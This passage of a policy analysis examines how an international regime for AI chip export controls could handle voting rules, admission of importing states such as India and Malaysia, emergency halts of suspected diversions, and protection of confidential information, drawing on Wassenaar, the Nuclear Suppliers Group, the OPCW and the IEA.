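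Consensus works against an importing state when it wants chips from the regime, because a supplier or a rival buyer could refuse. Under a reverse veto, an allocation of 5,000 H100-equivalents to Malaysia would go ahead as long as Malaysia supported it. Importing states would therefore want a reverse veto for releases, and suppliers would want one for new controls.

A reverse veto also gives a lot of power to whoever drafts the measure. At the World Trade Organization, independent panels write the rulings, so a government cannot write one in its own favour. If any member of a chip regime could propose a control that took effect automatically, the United States could impose whatever it liked and call it the regime's decision. If any member could propose an allocation on the same terms, the regime would soon promise more chips than exist. A reverse veto can therefore work only if someone other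 than the interested states drafts the proposal.

### Would importing states cause deadlock?

Suppliers might object that an export control regime with more members, particularly ones that want fewer controls, could never agree. So far, deadlock has come from within the existing regimes. In Wassenaar it has come from Russia, a founding member and large arms exporter. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China is a member, Chinese opposition has held up India's application to join. Mexico, Argentina and South Africa, which have long belonged to Wassenaar and depend on other countries for advanced chips, are not blamed in accounts of its troubles.

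The record is less reassuring than it looks. Wassenaar admits only states that produce or export relevant goods, so its history is little guide to how states that mainly import would behave. Smaller members might also have objected quietly without it ever becoming public. Russia had been a target of controls before it joined, so a sceptic could reasonably call its membership the first failed attempt to include such a state. But Wassenaar updated its lists with Russia as a member for a quarter of a century. The breakdown in agreement came after Russia started a war and other members imposed sanctions on it, and had little to do with dependence on imports.

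Some arithmetic helps to separate the effect of more members from the effect of one determined opponent. Suppose that each of 42 members has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is

0.99⁴² ≈ 0.66.

Now add ten importing states and suppose that each is five times as likely to object. The chance of agreement falls to

0.99⁴² × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.39.

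So the worry about numbers is justified under full consensus, but a single member that always objects does more damage than all ten newcomers, because it reduces a proposal's chance of passing to zero. The results change considerably under consensus minus one, where a proposal passes if no more than one member objects.

| Rule and circumstances | 42 existing members | With ten importing states added |
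|---|---|---|
| Full consensus | 66% | 39% |
| Full consensus, one existing member always objects | 0% | 0% |
| Consensus minus one | 93% | 77% |
| Consensus minus one, one existing member always objects | 66% | 40% |

With these invented odds, the enlarged club would agree more often under consensus minus one than the present club does under full consensus. The calculation somewhat overstates the rule's advantage, since importing states would often object together to a control that hurt all of them. But a shared grievance is a better reason for the suppliers to stop than one government's disagreement with the rest.

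### Rules between consensus and a majority

The smallest change would be a silence procedure, under which a text is adopted unless a member objects by a deadline. Wassenaar members used one in 2004 for a minor amendment to their reporting rules. It saves a meeting and forces a reluctant government to object openly rather than let the talks drag on, but a single objection still blocks the text.

Consensus minus one goes further. European governments adopted a version in January 1992, in what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, for use when a state had grossly violated its commitments. They used it that July to suspend Yugoslavia. Similarly, under the International Coffee Agreement, a lone country could no longer block a measure once voting reached a third round.

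A chip regime that included both Russia and China would probably need consensus minus two, because under consensus minus one the two could block proposals together. Requiring more objections to block a decision also weakens the importing states. Under consensus minus two, Malaysia and Thailand could not stop a control aimed at them unless a third country also objected. The five countries in the November rule could have blocked it together, but a supplier that expected this might propose controls on one country at a time. Allowing objections to be overridden only for serious breaches, as the European governments did, would protect importing states better, but it would not have ended the deadlock over chips, since the blocked proposals were ordinary additions to a list.

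Opt-outs let the majority proceed without binding the objector. Under CITES, the convention on international trade in endangered species, each member country has one vote, whether it imports or exports. Members can add a species to either of the two main control lists by a two-thirds majority, and the listing takes effect 90 days later for every member that has not entered a reservation. Japan has kept reservations on several whale species.

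In chip export controls, an opt-out would be worth far more to an exporting state than to an importing one. If the Netherlands opted out of a control on lithography machines, the control would fail. If Malaysia opted out of a control on AI chips, American and Taiwanese companies would still need a licence to ship there. Malaysia would escape only the duty to control its own re-exports, and suppliers would probably respond by treating it as a diversion risk.

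An opt-out would also not satisfy a government that wants to stop others from acting. A footnote to Wassenaar's founding text records that Russia and Ukraine regard the dual-use list as a "reference list" to help in selecting goods. Russia therefore already had a looser relationship to the list than most members when it began vetoing additions.

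## Admitting importing states to supplier clubs

India was once a target of supplier clubs and now belongs to three of them. Its case helps distinguish the right to buy from a vote on the rules, two things importing states often want together.

India's 1974 nuclear test, which led to the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had sold India, as the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* recounts. In 1992 the group's members agreed to sell reactors, fuel and other core nuclear goods only to states that opened all their nuclear facilities to IAEA inspectors. The rule exempted the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises, which had all tested a weapon before 1967. India had not signed the treaty and would not open its weapons facilities, so it could buy almost none of these goods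 from the group's members.

### The exemption of 2008

The United States wanted closer relations with India and asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to make an exception. The members, including China, agreed by consensus on 6 September 2008, according to the group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008). The peace organisation WILPF accused the United States of using "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had opposed the deal.

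The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008) lists what India had done or promised in return:

- separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, in stages, and declare the civilian ones to the IAEA;
- accept IAEA inspections of the civilian facilities;
- sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, for those facilities;
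- keep enrichment and reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material, from states that lacked it;
- run an effective national system of export controls;
- match its control lists to the group's and follow the group's guidelines;
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work towards a treaty against producing more bomb material.

India kept its weapons, and its military facilities stayed closed to inspectors. It soon signed cooperation agreements with suppliers including France, Russia, Canada and Kazakhstan. The exemption allowed members to sell to India but did not require them to. Australia agreed to sell it uranium only in July 2026, according to *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years* (Dutta, 2026).

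India also got no vote. The group's chair was supposed to consult it about changes to the guidelines, mainly so that India could keep following them. In June 2011 the members tightened their conditions for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, in part by requiring buyers to have joined the NPT. The 2008 text had left such sales under the ordinary rules, so the members could exclude India without reopening the exemption. India's foreign minister told parliament that he expected the members to honour the 2008 decision, according to domain-b's *India expects NSG members to abide by 2008 clean waiver* (2011), but he had no way to make them.

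Brazil and Argentina got a better result from the same revision because they were members. Other governments wanted to require buyers to have an Additional Protocol, which neither country had signed. The final text accepted their joint inspection system as an alternative for the time being.

### Three admissions and one failure

By then India was seeking full membership of the clubs. It first tried to join the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group founded in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles and drones that can carry weapons of mass destruction. Italy blocked the application in October 2015 over an unrelated matter, according to Arms Control Today's *India Joins Ballistic Missile Initiatives* (2016). Most observers took the matter to be India's prosecution of two Italian marines. India became the 35th member in June 2016. It then joined Wassenaar in December 2017 and the Australia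 Group, which covers materials for chemical and biological weapons, in January 2018.

India applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, and Pakistan, which is also outside the NPT, applied a few days later. The US secretary of state, John Kerry, wrote to doubtful governments asking them to "agree not to block consensus" (Kimball, 2016, *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid*). When the group met in Seoul that June, China opposed discussing any individual applicant. The Hindu reported that Brazil and Turkey wanted the group to settle its criteria first, and that Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland raised the NPT. Indian officials counted at least 32 of the 48 members on their side. According to Kimball, some of India's public supporters also wanted a common approach to all such applications before the group decided on any of them.

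| Club | Do its admission factors include the NPT? | Is China a member? | India's application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime | No | No | Blocked in 2015, accepted in 2016 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Yes | No | Accepted in 2017 |
| Australia Group | No | No | Accepted in 2018 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Yes, or a regional equivalent | Yes | Undecided since 2016 |

The NPT explains only part of this. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called membership of the treaty "a mandatory standard" for joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to the group's own account, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), treaty membership is one of several factors that the group's members should consider, and the group accepts certain regional treaties instead. Argentina and Brazil joined the group before they joined the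 NPT, though by then they had opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. Wassenaar also counts the NPT among its factors, but it admitted India, which is not a party to the treaty.

The objection still had substance, because more than 180 states had given up any right to nuclear weapons by joining the NPT, and India was asking for a vote on nuclear exports without doing the same. However, a listed factor for admission stops an applicant only if a member insists on it. China had accepted the 2008 exemption but was willing to insist on NPT membership in the one club where it had a vote.

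China also had to consider Pakistan, a close partner to which it had sold reactors. Pakistan's application was weaker than India's, because a network run by the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. If India had joined first, it could have vetoed Pakistan's admission indefinitely. In November 2016 China called for a formula covering all states outside the NPT, to be followed by individual applications, according to *NSG Launches Two-Step Intergovernmental Process* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2016).

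The group has not since agreed on such a formula. In 2018 it noted that discussions about the applications were continuing. Its 2022 statement to the NPT review conference, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026), still mentioned the participation of states outside the treaty. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), the equivalent speech from May 2026, left the subject out. India is still collecting expressions of support, and in June 2026 Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to India's application (Tribune, *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*, 2026).

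### What membership changed for India

Joining the Missile Technology Control Regime, like joining the other clubs, gave India no right to buy the goods they control. An official familiar with India's application told Arms Control Today that one of its main aims was to help India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India has not yet been admitted to that group.

The best evidence of a practical benefit comes from American licensing. In August 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved India into the top group for Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception that lets American firms ship many controlled goods without an individual licence. The bureau cited India's membership of three of the four clubs. However, South Africa also belonged to three and stayed in the lower group, with Singapore and Taiwan, which belonged to none. The United States had named India a "Major Defense Partner"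 in 2016, and that relationship probably mattered more than the memberships.

Membership in supplier clubs seems to have done very little to improve access to AI chips. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put India in Tier 2, with a national cap, along with 22 other Wassenaar members, including Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. It put Taiwan, which is not a member, in Tier 1. This is discouraging for importing states that hope joining a supplier club will get them more chips. India later joined Pax Silica, to which it could contribute engineers.

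Membership had more effect on India's own export controls, but much of that effect came before India joined. In 2005, while negotiating with Washington, India passed a law against exports that could help make weapons of mass destruction. In 2017, some months before Wassenaar admitted it, India extended its control list to the electronics, computers and other dual-use goods on Wassenaar's list. Members have the most influence over an applicant before they admit it, because it has to convince every one of them.

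Existing members have much less leverage over a state once they have admitted it. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped about 1,100 servers with advanced AI processors to Russia between April and August. Days later, the United States sanctioned a group of Indian companies for supplying Russia. India's foreign ministry replied that its understanding was that the companies had broken no Indian law. India does not apply other countries' sanctions, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, to which both countries belong, names no forbidden destinations. A chip club that wanted a new member to refuse particular buyers would have to make that a condition of entry.

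### What Brazil gave up

Brazil gave up more than India did and got a vote in return. In the 1980s its armed forces ran a secret nuclear programme, and its governments rejected the NPT as discriminatory. In 1990 Brazil closed a shaft that the military had dug for a nuclear test. It then agreed to let Argentina and the IAEA inspect all its nuclear facilities. In 1995 it renounced long-range military missiles, passed an export-control law and joined the MTCR. It entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1996 and the NPT in 1998, but kept its uranium enrichment and space rockets.

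Brazil later chaired the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2023–24, after Argentina and before South Africa, both of which had also been outsiders. South Africa had dismantled six nuclear bombs before it joined. India, which gave up no weapons, has access to nuclear trade but no vote in the group.

India's exemption, unlike its three memberships, opened a trade that had been closed to it for decades. A country such as Malaysia might therefore do better to negotiate access to chips before seeking membership, but it should also try to stop suppliers from changing the terms without its consent, as they did to India in 2011.

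### Which chip importers could qualify

Supplier clubs do not exclude states for being importers. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, most of its members are "major importers of nuclear items". The group asks that a new member be able to supply controlled goods, including goods in transit. A chip club with the same test could admit countries that package, assemble or re-export chips, even if none of them could block the world's supply. These countries would also need a working export-control law, and the importers discussed so far differ considerably in this respect.

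| Country | Claim to be a supplier | Export-control law |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Chip plants and transit trade | In force since 2003; covers transit |
| Malaysia | Chip packaging and transit trade | Passed in 2010; permits required for re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | Re-export trade | General law, but a history of diversion |
| Thailand | Electronics assembly | Passed in 2019; slow to take full effect |
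| Brazil | Small chip industry | Covers nuclear, missile, chemical and biological goods; would need extending to chips |
| Indonesia | Small electronics industry | No comprehensive law |

Singapore and Malaysia could probably qualify soon. Brazil has belonged to supplier clubs the longest but would need a new control list, and Indonesia would have to start almost from the beginning. If the club required proof of enforcement as well as a law, the Emirates might have to wait too.

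Joining would commit these governments to refusing sales to third countries. Malaysia would have to license re-exports of chips, check its decisions against other members' refusals and perhaps turn away buyers from China, its largest trading partner. MTCR members are also expected to get the original supplier's consent before re-exporting certain goods. A chip club would also need to cover remote access, so members would have to check data-centre customers as well as shipments.

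This enforcement is suppliers' main reason to admit importers. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. If it had voted for a control, however, it would be enforcing its own rule, which its government could defend at home more easily than a favour to Washington. The argument is weaker if Singapore voted against the control, or if the club adopted an American list that was already final.

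### Whether new members help the next applicant

States outside a club can expect little help from recent members. In the 2011 revision, Brazil and Argentina protected their own inspection system, while India lost out. At Seoul, Brazil wanted admission criteria settled first, although the group had admitted Brazil before it joined the NPT. According to Tropepi, South Africa used its year as chair to hold a seminar for African governments that apply the group's guidelines or are considering doing so, but this gave them information and no vote. New members may still argue for outsiders in private.

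Chip importers admitted to a supplier club would have an extra reason not to argue for admitting others. If Malaysia were a member and Indonesia were not, investors looking for a reliable supply of chips might choose Malaysia for their data centres, so Malaysia could lose business by helping Indonesia to join.

It could also keep Indonesia out, because under a consensus rule every new member gains a veto over later applicants. China agreed to apply the MTCR guidelines, but its application to join remains under review, according to NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*. India can now block it. Suppose that a chip club admits five rival importers one at a time, and that each has a 10 per cent chance of objecting to any later applicant. The first faces no objection from the other four, while the fifth has only a

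0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

chance of getting past them, before the older members have their say.

Admitting the five together would avoid this if all were ready at the same time. New members could instead promise not to block later applicants. In December 2016 Rafael Grossi, the former chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, circulated a draft formula that reportedly asked any newly admitted state outside the NPT to make such a promise to the next one. The members did not adopt it. The promise would be hard to enforce, because a government could object on other grounds, as Italy did to India.

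A chip club could instead decide its control list by consensus but admit new members by a two-thirds vote, based on published criteria. Under that rule, India's 32 supporters at Seoul would have been exactly enough to admit it.

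## Leaving urgent decisions to a small executive body

Most of the bodies described so far meet too rarely to stop a smuggled shipment. The IAEA's board normally meets five times a year, and Wassenaar members can usually add items to their control list only once a year. If a board met every three months, a problem would wait six weeks on average for the next meeting, while a trader in Kuala Lumpur can fly servers out the same evening. New ways around the rules, such as renting compute through shell companies, spread more slowly, but a regime may have only days to respond before other buyers copy them.

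A treaty can handle urgent decisions by letting an official or a few governments act first and having the other parties decide later. An importing state needs to know who can act against it, how soon it can respond, and what happens if the other parties cannot agree.

### Inspections that go ahead by default

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that its 193 member states comply. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, under a procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*:

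1. The requesting state sends its request, with the information behind its suspicion, to the OPCW's Director-General and its 41-member Executive Council at the same time.
2. The Director-General checks that the request is complete and starts preparing the inspection.
3. The council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. This takes three quarters of all its members, who must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected one can vote.
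4. The Director-General gives the inspected state at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country.
5. The inspectors establish the facts. The inspected state must give them access but may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons.
6. The council reviews the inspectors' report and decides whether the requesting state abused its right. If so, it considers whether that state should bear some of the cost.

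Stopping an inspection takes three quarters of the council's 41 members, or 31 votes. If both states in the dispute sit on the council, 39 members can vote, and any nine of them can save the inspection by voting for it, abstaining or not turning up. Ordinary decisions of substance need a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes, according to NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*. If inspections needed that majority to go ahead, 14 members could block one. The council can be fairly large because the inspection does not have to wait for the council to act.

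The later steps are slower. Once the inspectors reach the country, the government can keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours, though it has to record the vehicles that leave. A pallet of servers, unlike a chemical plant, could be moved in that time.

A government can also ask for an explanation before demanding an inspection. The other state has ten days to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the requesting state can ask for a special session of the council, which both states may attend even if they are not members. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues does not give a state under discussion this right.

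### Who sits on the council

OPCW members elect the council for two-year terms, taking into account geography, the importance of the chemical industry, and political and security interests, according to OPCW's *Executive Council*. Africa and Asia have nine seats each, Western Europe and its associated states ten, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, and Eastern Europe five. The last seat alternates between Asia and Latin America. Of these seats, 16 normally go to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions.

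Ranking states within regions helps countries such as Brazil, as it does on the IAEA's board. But industry seats are not permanent. Russia, which has a large chemical industry, failed to win re-election in November 2023.

A chip regime could reserve seats for states with large data-centre capacity, as the OPCW does for states with large chemical industries. The OPCW formula gives Asia four such seats, and on a chip council China, Japan, India and South Korea would probably take them. Malaysia and Singapore would have to take turns with other Asian states in the region's remaining five seats, so they would do better if the regime made South-East Asia a separate region.

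### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

As of July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have asked for less formal missions, including in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain and Malaysia. The United States prefers to try diplomacy first in most cases, according to the U.S. State Department (2024). A formal request is also risky for the accuser, which has to show other governments some of its intelligence. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect looks innocent. The accused state can also respond by requesting an inspection itself.

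Syria was the obvious place to use a challenge inspection. In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. In May 2026, after the fall of the Assad government, inspectors found undeclared chemical munitions in Syria, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). A challenge inspection might have found them years earlier. But the country requesting it would have needed to know where to look, and Assad's officials would have controlled access to the site.

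The OPCW might also struggle to send a team quickly. By May 2025, 51 member states had not named the airports or ports where inspectors could enter, and 49 had not confirmed the two-year visas that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. The OPCW is also missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mainly because the United States has not paid, according to Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, only the members of the Executive Council would pay for the regular budget, so the United States or China could cripple the system by withholding its share.

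Supplier states might not use a similar procedure for chips. The US government can already stop a shipment before it leaves the factory, without showing its evidence to anyone. It would need an international procedure mainly for chips that had already reached another country, where its officials cannot seize them.

### Emergency oil stocks

The International Energy Agency (IEA), a different body from the IAEA, has an emergency procedure designed for importers. Industrial countries that depended on imported oil founded it in 1974, after Arab producers had cut off supplies to some of them. The founding agreement, as published by the Latvian legal site Likumi.lv, lets the agency's staff start the procedure by finding that members have lost, or will soon lose, at least 7 per cent of their oil supply. The steps that follow have deadlines:

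- A committee of member governments meets within 48 hours to check the figures, and reports within another 48.
- The Governing Board, on which every member sits, meets within 48 hours of the report.
- Emergency measures go ahead unless the board stops or changes them within a further 48 hours, by a special majority.
- Members then have 15 days to carry out the measures, which include cutting consumption and sharing the available oil.

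The decision can therefore take up to eight days, and the measures may not be in place until day 23. A single country can also claim a share of the others' oil if its own losses exceed 7 per cent of consumption. If the staff do not act within 72 hours of a member's request, that member can take the matter to the other governments, who can start the measures by majority vote. Both rights would benefit an importing state in a chip regime, because an official reluctant to annoy a supplier could not block the importer's request by ignoring it.

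In practice, IEA members have relied on agreed releases from their reserves, and they seem never to have used the sharing system. Their sixth and latest release came after war broke out in the Middle East on 28 February 2026 and almost closed the Strait of Hormuz. Governments held an extraordinary meeting on 10 March and agreed unanimously the next day to release 400 million barrels, according to the IEA (2026). Bloomberg's *IEA Proposes Massive Release of Emergency Oil Stockpiles* (2026) reported that Japan had said it would release oil whatever the others decided.

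Delivering the oil took much longer. Asian and Pacific members made stocks available immediately, but those in Europe and the Americas planned to start only at the end of March, according to an IEA update (2026). The US share of 172 million barrels was to take about 120 days to deliver, according to Fuel Oil News' *IEA Countries to Release Oil Amid Middle East Conflict* (2026). By mid-October members had released about 330 million barrels, as reported in Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026).

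The IEA's 32 member governments could agree in a day because they all wanted cheaper oil and each controlled its own reserves. A chip regime would include sellers as well as buyers, and the buyers would have no reserves unless suppliers had pledged chips in advance. Emergency powers over chips would therefore be easier to use against importing states than to help them, also because one order can stop a shipment while replacing lost supply takes months. To balance this, the treaty could set a numerical trigger, like the IEA's, that lets a member draw on a pool of pledged chips if it suddenly loses much of its expected supply.

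### The thirty-day power

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues lets the Director-General of its technical body act immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The Director-General can then change the limits on training runs, the size at which a chip cluster needs monitoring, and the boundaries of forbidden research. A change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it.

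For example, the Director-General could halve the cluster limit from 16 H100-equivalents to 8. A Thai university with 12 H100s, previously free of monitoring, would have to move them to a declared facility or split them up. If the council did not approve the change, the old limit would return a month later, perhaps after the university had paid for the move. The Thai government would have had no right to a hearing.

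The Director-General could also get around the thirty-day limit, because the article does not forbid ordering the same change again when it lapses. Twelve such orders would cover almost a year. The council's power to dismiss the Director-General gives some protection to the United States and China, but not to Thailand.

This power does not cover individual shipments, which the draft treaty controls in advance. Parties must give 14 days' notice of any transfer of AI chips, and the technical body must approve the transfer. If the United States and China disagreed about a transfer to Malaysia, Malaysia could wait indefinitely for its chips. If they disagreed about an emergency change, the old limit would instead return.

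To investigate suspected cheating, Scher and colleagues borrow the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse the default, so that an inspection goes ahead only if every council member agrees. This means that only the United States and China can block inspections of their own sites. Once the council agrees, the inspected state has 24 hours to open the site.

### A suspected diversion through Malaysia

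The chip regime could combine the best parts of these procedures. Suppose a Malaysian company has imported 2,000 H100s in 250 servers for a data centre in Johor. American officials learn that a freight firm has booked the servers on a flight to Hong Kong. The regime has a director, who heads its technical staff, and a council of seven: the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and three elected importing states. Malaysia is not currently on the council.

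| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The US government reports the booking to the director, with its evidence. |
| Hour 6 | The director orders a provisional halt and notifies Malaysia, whose customs officers hold the servers. |
| Hour 18 | The council's time to cancel the halt runs out. |
| Hour 42 | Malaysia must have acknowledged the notice. |
| Day 5 | Malaysia sends its explanation, with documents from the buyer and the freight firm. |
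| Day 7 | The council hears Malaysia, the buyer and the US government. |
| Day 10 | The council confirms the halt, or it lapses. |
| Day 40 | A confirmed halt ends, and any further restriction needs an ordinary decision. |

The 12-hour limit for cancelling comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The limits of 36 hours for acknowledging a concern and five days for answering it come from Scher and colleagues, who halved the convention's ten-day limit for answering because AI changes quickly.

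Malaysia has to hear about the halt at once, because only its own officers can lawfully hold goods on its territory. An official who gets early notice might warn the smugglers, so the notice and the order to hold the servers should go out together. If the chips were still in Taiwan, the supplier could stop them without Malaysia's help and would be tempted to skip the notice and the hearing. The treaty should therefore apply the same timetable to halts that a supplier orders under its own law. Otherwise the United States could use its national powers to avoid the shared procedure whenever it was inconvenient.

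A mistaken inspection mostly wastes time and causes embarrassment, but a mistaken halt leaves expensive equipment idle, so cancelling a halt should take fewer votes than the three quarters needed to stop an inspection. The United States, as the accuser, would not vote, leaving six members. If a simple majority could cancel the halt, the three importing states would need one supplier to join them. Confirming the halt on day 10 could require two thirds, or four votes, with at least one from an importing state.

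The same timetable would work quite differently under other bodies.

| | US–China council | Seven-member mixed council | Board of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling within 12 hours | Either power alone, by veto | Four of six votes | A majority, if enough governments reply in time |
| Malaysia's hearing | Only by invitation | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Confirming on day 10 | Both powers | Four of six votes, including an importer's | A majority at a special session |
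| Governments that see the evidence | 2 | 7 | 35 |

A council of only the United States and China would be poorly suited to judging cases of smuggling to China. China could cancel the halt on the first day, even though the servers were bound for its own territory. If the treaty barred interested states from voting, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, neither member could vote and nobody would be left to decide.

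The full board would have the most legitimacy, and the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that size alone need not delay the first step. The hearing would be harder because 35 governments would have to send informed delegates within a week, and suppliers would be reluctant to show secret evidence to so many. The mixed council seems the best of the three for confirming a halt. It could still report each case to the board, which would elect the council's importing members and could replace them.

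### Keeping emergencies exceptional

Governments tend to go on using emergency powers because ordinary procedures are slower and more open to challenge. In the United States, the law behind export controls lapsed in August 2001, and President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to keep them in force. Presidents kept renewing the emergency each year, even after a 2018 law gave most of the controls a permanent basis. Urgent procedures have also become usual for chip controls. The rules of October 2022, October 2023, January 2025 and November 2026 were all interim final rules, open to public comment only after they were issued.

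Halts are more open to this kind of abuse than challenge inspections. A government that requests an inspection has to defend its accusation in public, but a supplier that asks for a halt may bear almost none of the cost. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each H100, ten idle days would cost the Malaysian company

2,000 × $2 × 24 × 10 = $960,000.

The chips themselves would be worth about $62.5 million at the 2025 prices that Scher and colleagues give. If a halt were certain to prevent a diversion and only the value of the chips mattered, it would be worthwhile whenever the chance of diversion exceeded

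0.96 ÷ 62.5 ≈ 1.5 per cent.

That reasoning would let an official halt almost any shipment through a busy port. The trigger should therefore be specific evidence about the shipment, such as a forged delivery record or chips moving without the required notice. General suspicion of a country would not be enough.

Time limits also need a rule that prevents the director from halting the same shipment again without new evidence. Limiting the total number of days would work better than capping the number of halts. Scher and colleagues allow 20 challenge inspections per country each year, but the same cap on ten-day halts could delay a country's imports for 200 days.

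The director should also publish how many halts they order against each country and how many the council confirms. If the director ordered thirty halts against Malaysia in a year and the council confirmed three, Malaysia would have good evidence of misuse. A very high confirmation rate would be harder to interpret, since either a careful director or a council that approved everything could produce it. A review for abuse like the Chemical Weapons Convention's could also discourage false alarms, especially if the accuser had to compensate the buyer for a halt requested in bad faith.

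A seat on the council would let an importing state question the evidence before the halt was confirmed, because a later report would come too late to help the buyer. But that state might itself gain from the halt. If Indonesia were competing with Malaysia for data centres, it could vote to confirm a doubtful halt affecting Malaysia in the hope of attracting investors. Having three importing members from different regions, rather than one, would make this less likely. Each should have to explain its vote in writing to the board that elected it.

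## Protecting secrets when importing states sit on control bodies

An importing state on an emergency council can question a halt only if it sees the evidence. In the Johor example, the tip about the flight to Hong Kong might have come from an informant at the freight firm. A careless remark by any of the seven governments on the council could expose the informant. Suppliers will probably raise this risk whenever importing states ask for a seat.

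### What a chip body would have to see

| Material | Why the body needs it | Who is harmed if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence on smuggling | To judge whether a suspicion justifies a halt or a refusal | Informants and the agencies that rely on them |
| Companies' orders and designs | To assess licence applications and count chips against a quota | Chip designers, and buyers whose rivals learn their plans |
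| Data-centre locations and security | To check that chips are where their owners say | The operator and the host country, if thieves, hackers or an enemy's air force use the details |
| Reasons for a refusal | To see whether officials treat similar buyers alike | The refused buyer's reputation, and the supplier's sources |

Importing states would therefore have secrets of their own in these files, above all about their data centres. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would find existing chips through means such as supply-chain records, power consumption and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the risks of their plan. A whistleblower in a Malaysian data centre, for example, might have more to fear from a leak than any American official would.

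### The rules for chemical weapons inspectors

OPCW inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites, so they can come across trade secrets that have nothing to do with weapons. The basic rules are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, known as the Confidentiality Annex, which is part of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A policy that the OPCW (2017) last revised in 2017 adds the details:

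- A state that supplies confidential information chooses one of three grades for it, according to how much damage disclosure would do. A list of a plant's customers, with the quantities sold to each, is one of the policy's examples for the top grade.
- The grade determines how people must store and handle a document. Whether someone may read it depends on a separate test, the "need to know". Nobody can demand a file because of rank or a seat on the council.
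- Every member state receives certain information regardless of its grade, including other members' annual declarations and general reports on the results of inspections.
- A state gets at least 30 days' notice before an OPCW employee receives clearance to read confidential information about it.
- Plans and photographs of a site can stay there under lock and key. Inspection reports contain only facts relevant to compliance, and staff can turn them into "less sensitive forms" before sending them to other governments.

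Most of this would suit a chip regime. With separate tests for grade and access, a council member could read a top-grade file on the shipment it was voting on without gaining access to files on other buyers. The 30-day notice period would need changing, because the council would have only 10 days to confirm a halt. Council members would have to get their clearances when they took their seats.

The penalties for leaking are weaker. The OPCW's Director-General investigates breaches, disciplines staff and, in serious cases, can lift their immunity so that national courts can try them. Former staff can lose certain financial benefits. A government that seems responsible for a breach has to help the investigation and take legal action at home, and the Director-General may raise the matter with the Executive Council. The OPCW is not liable for breaches by its staff, so under the same rule a chip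 company whose design was leaked by the regime's staff could not claim compensation from the regime.

Disputes between a member state and the OPCW over a breach of confidentiality go to a commission of 20 people, four from each region, who serve in a personal capacity. Iran's representative became its chair in 2017 (OPCW), so the large chemical producers do not control it. The commission had never had a real case by 2016 (OPCW, 2016), and it was still practising on mock cases in 2024 (Melono, 2024, *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*). This may be because serious disputes are rare, or because governments see little point in bringing them to the commission.

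### What the IAEA's inspectors know and its board does not

IAEA inspectors collect detailed measurements and plant designs, and the Director General reports to the board on what they mean. The IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), a letter from Iran's ambassador, quotes the rules in Iran's inspection agreement. The agency may give the board specific information only to the extent that its inspection work requires. It may publish summarised totals of nuclear material if the board decides to and the states concerned agree. Iran can also insist that inspectors read especially sensitive designs on Iranian premises.

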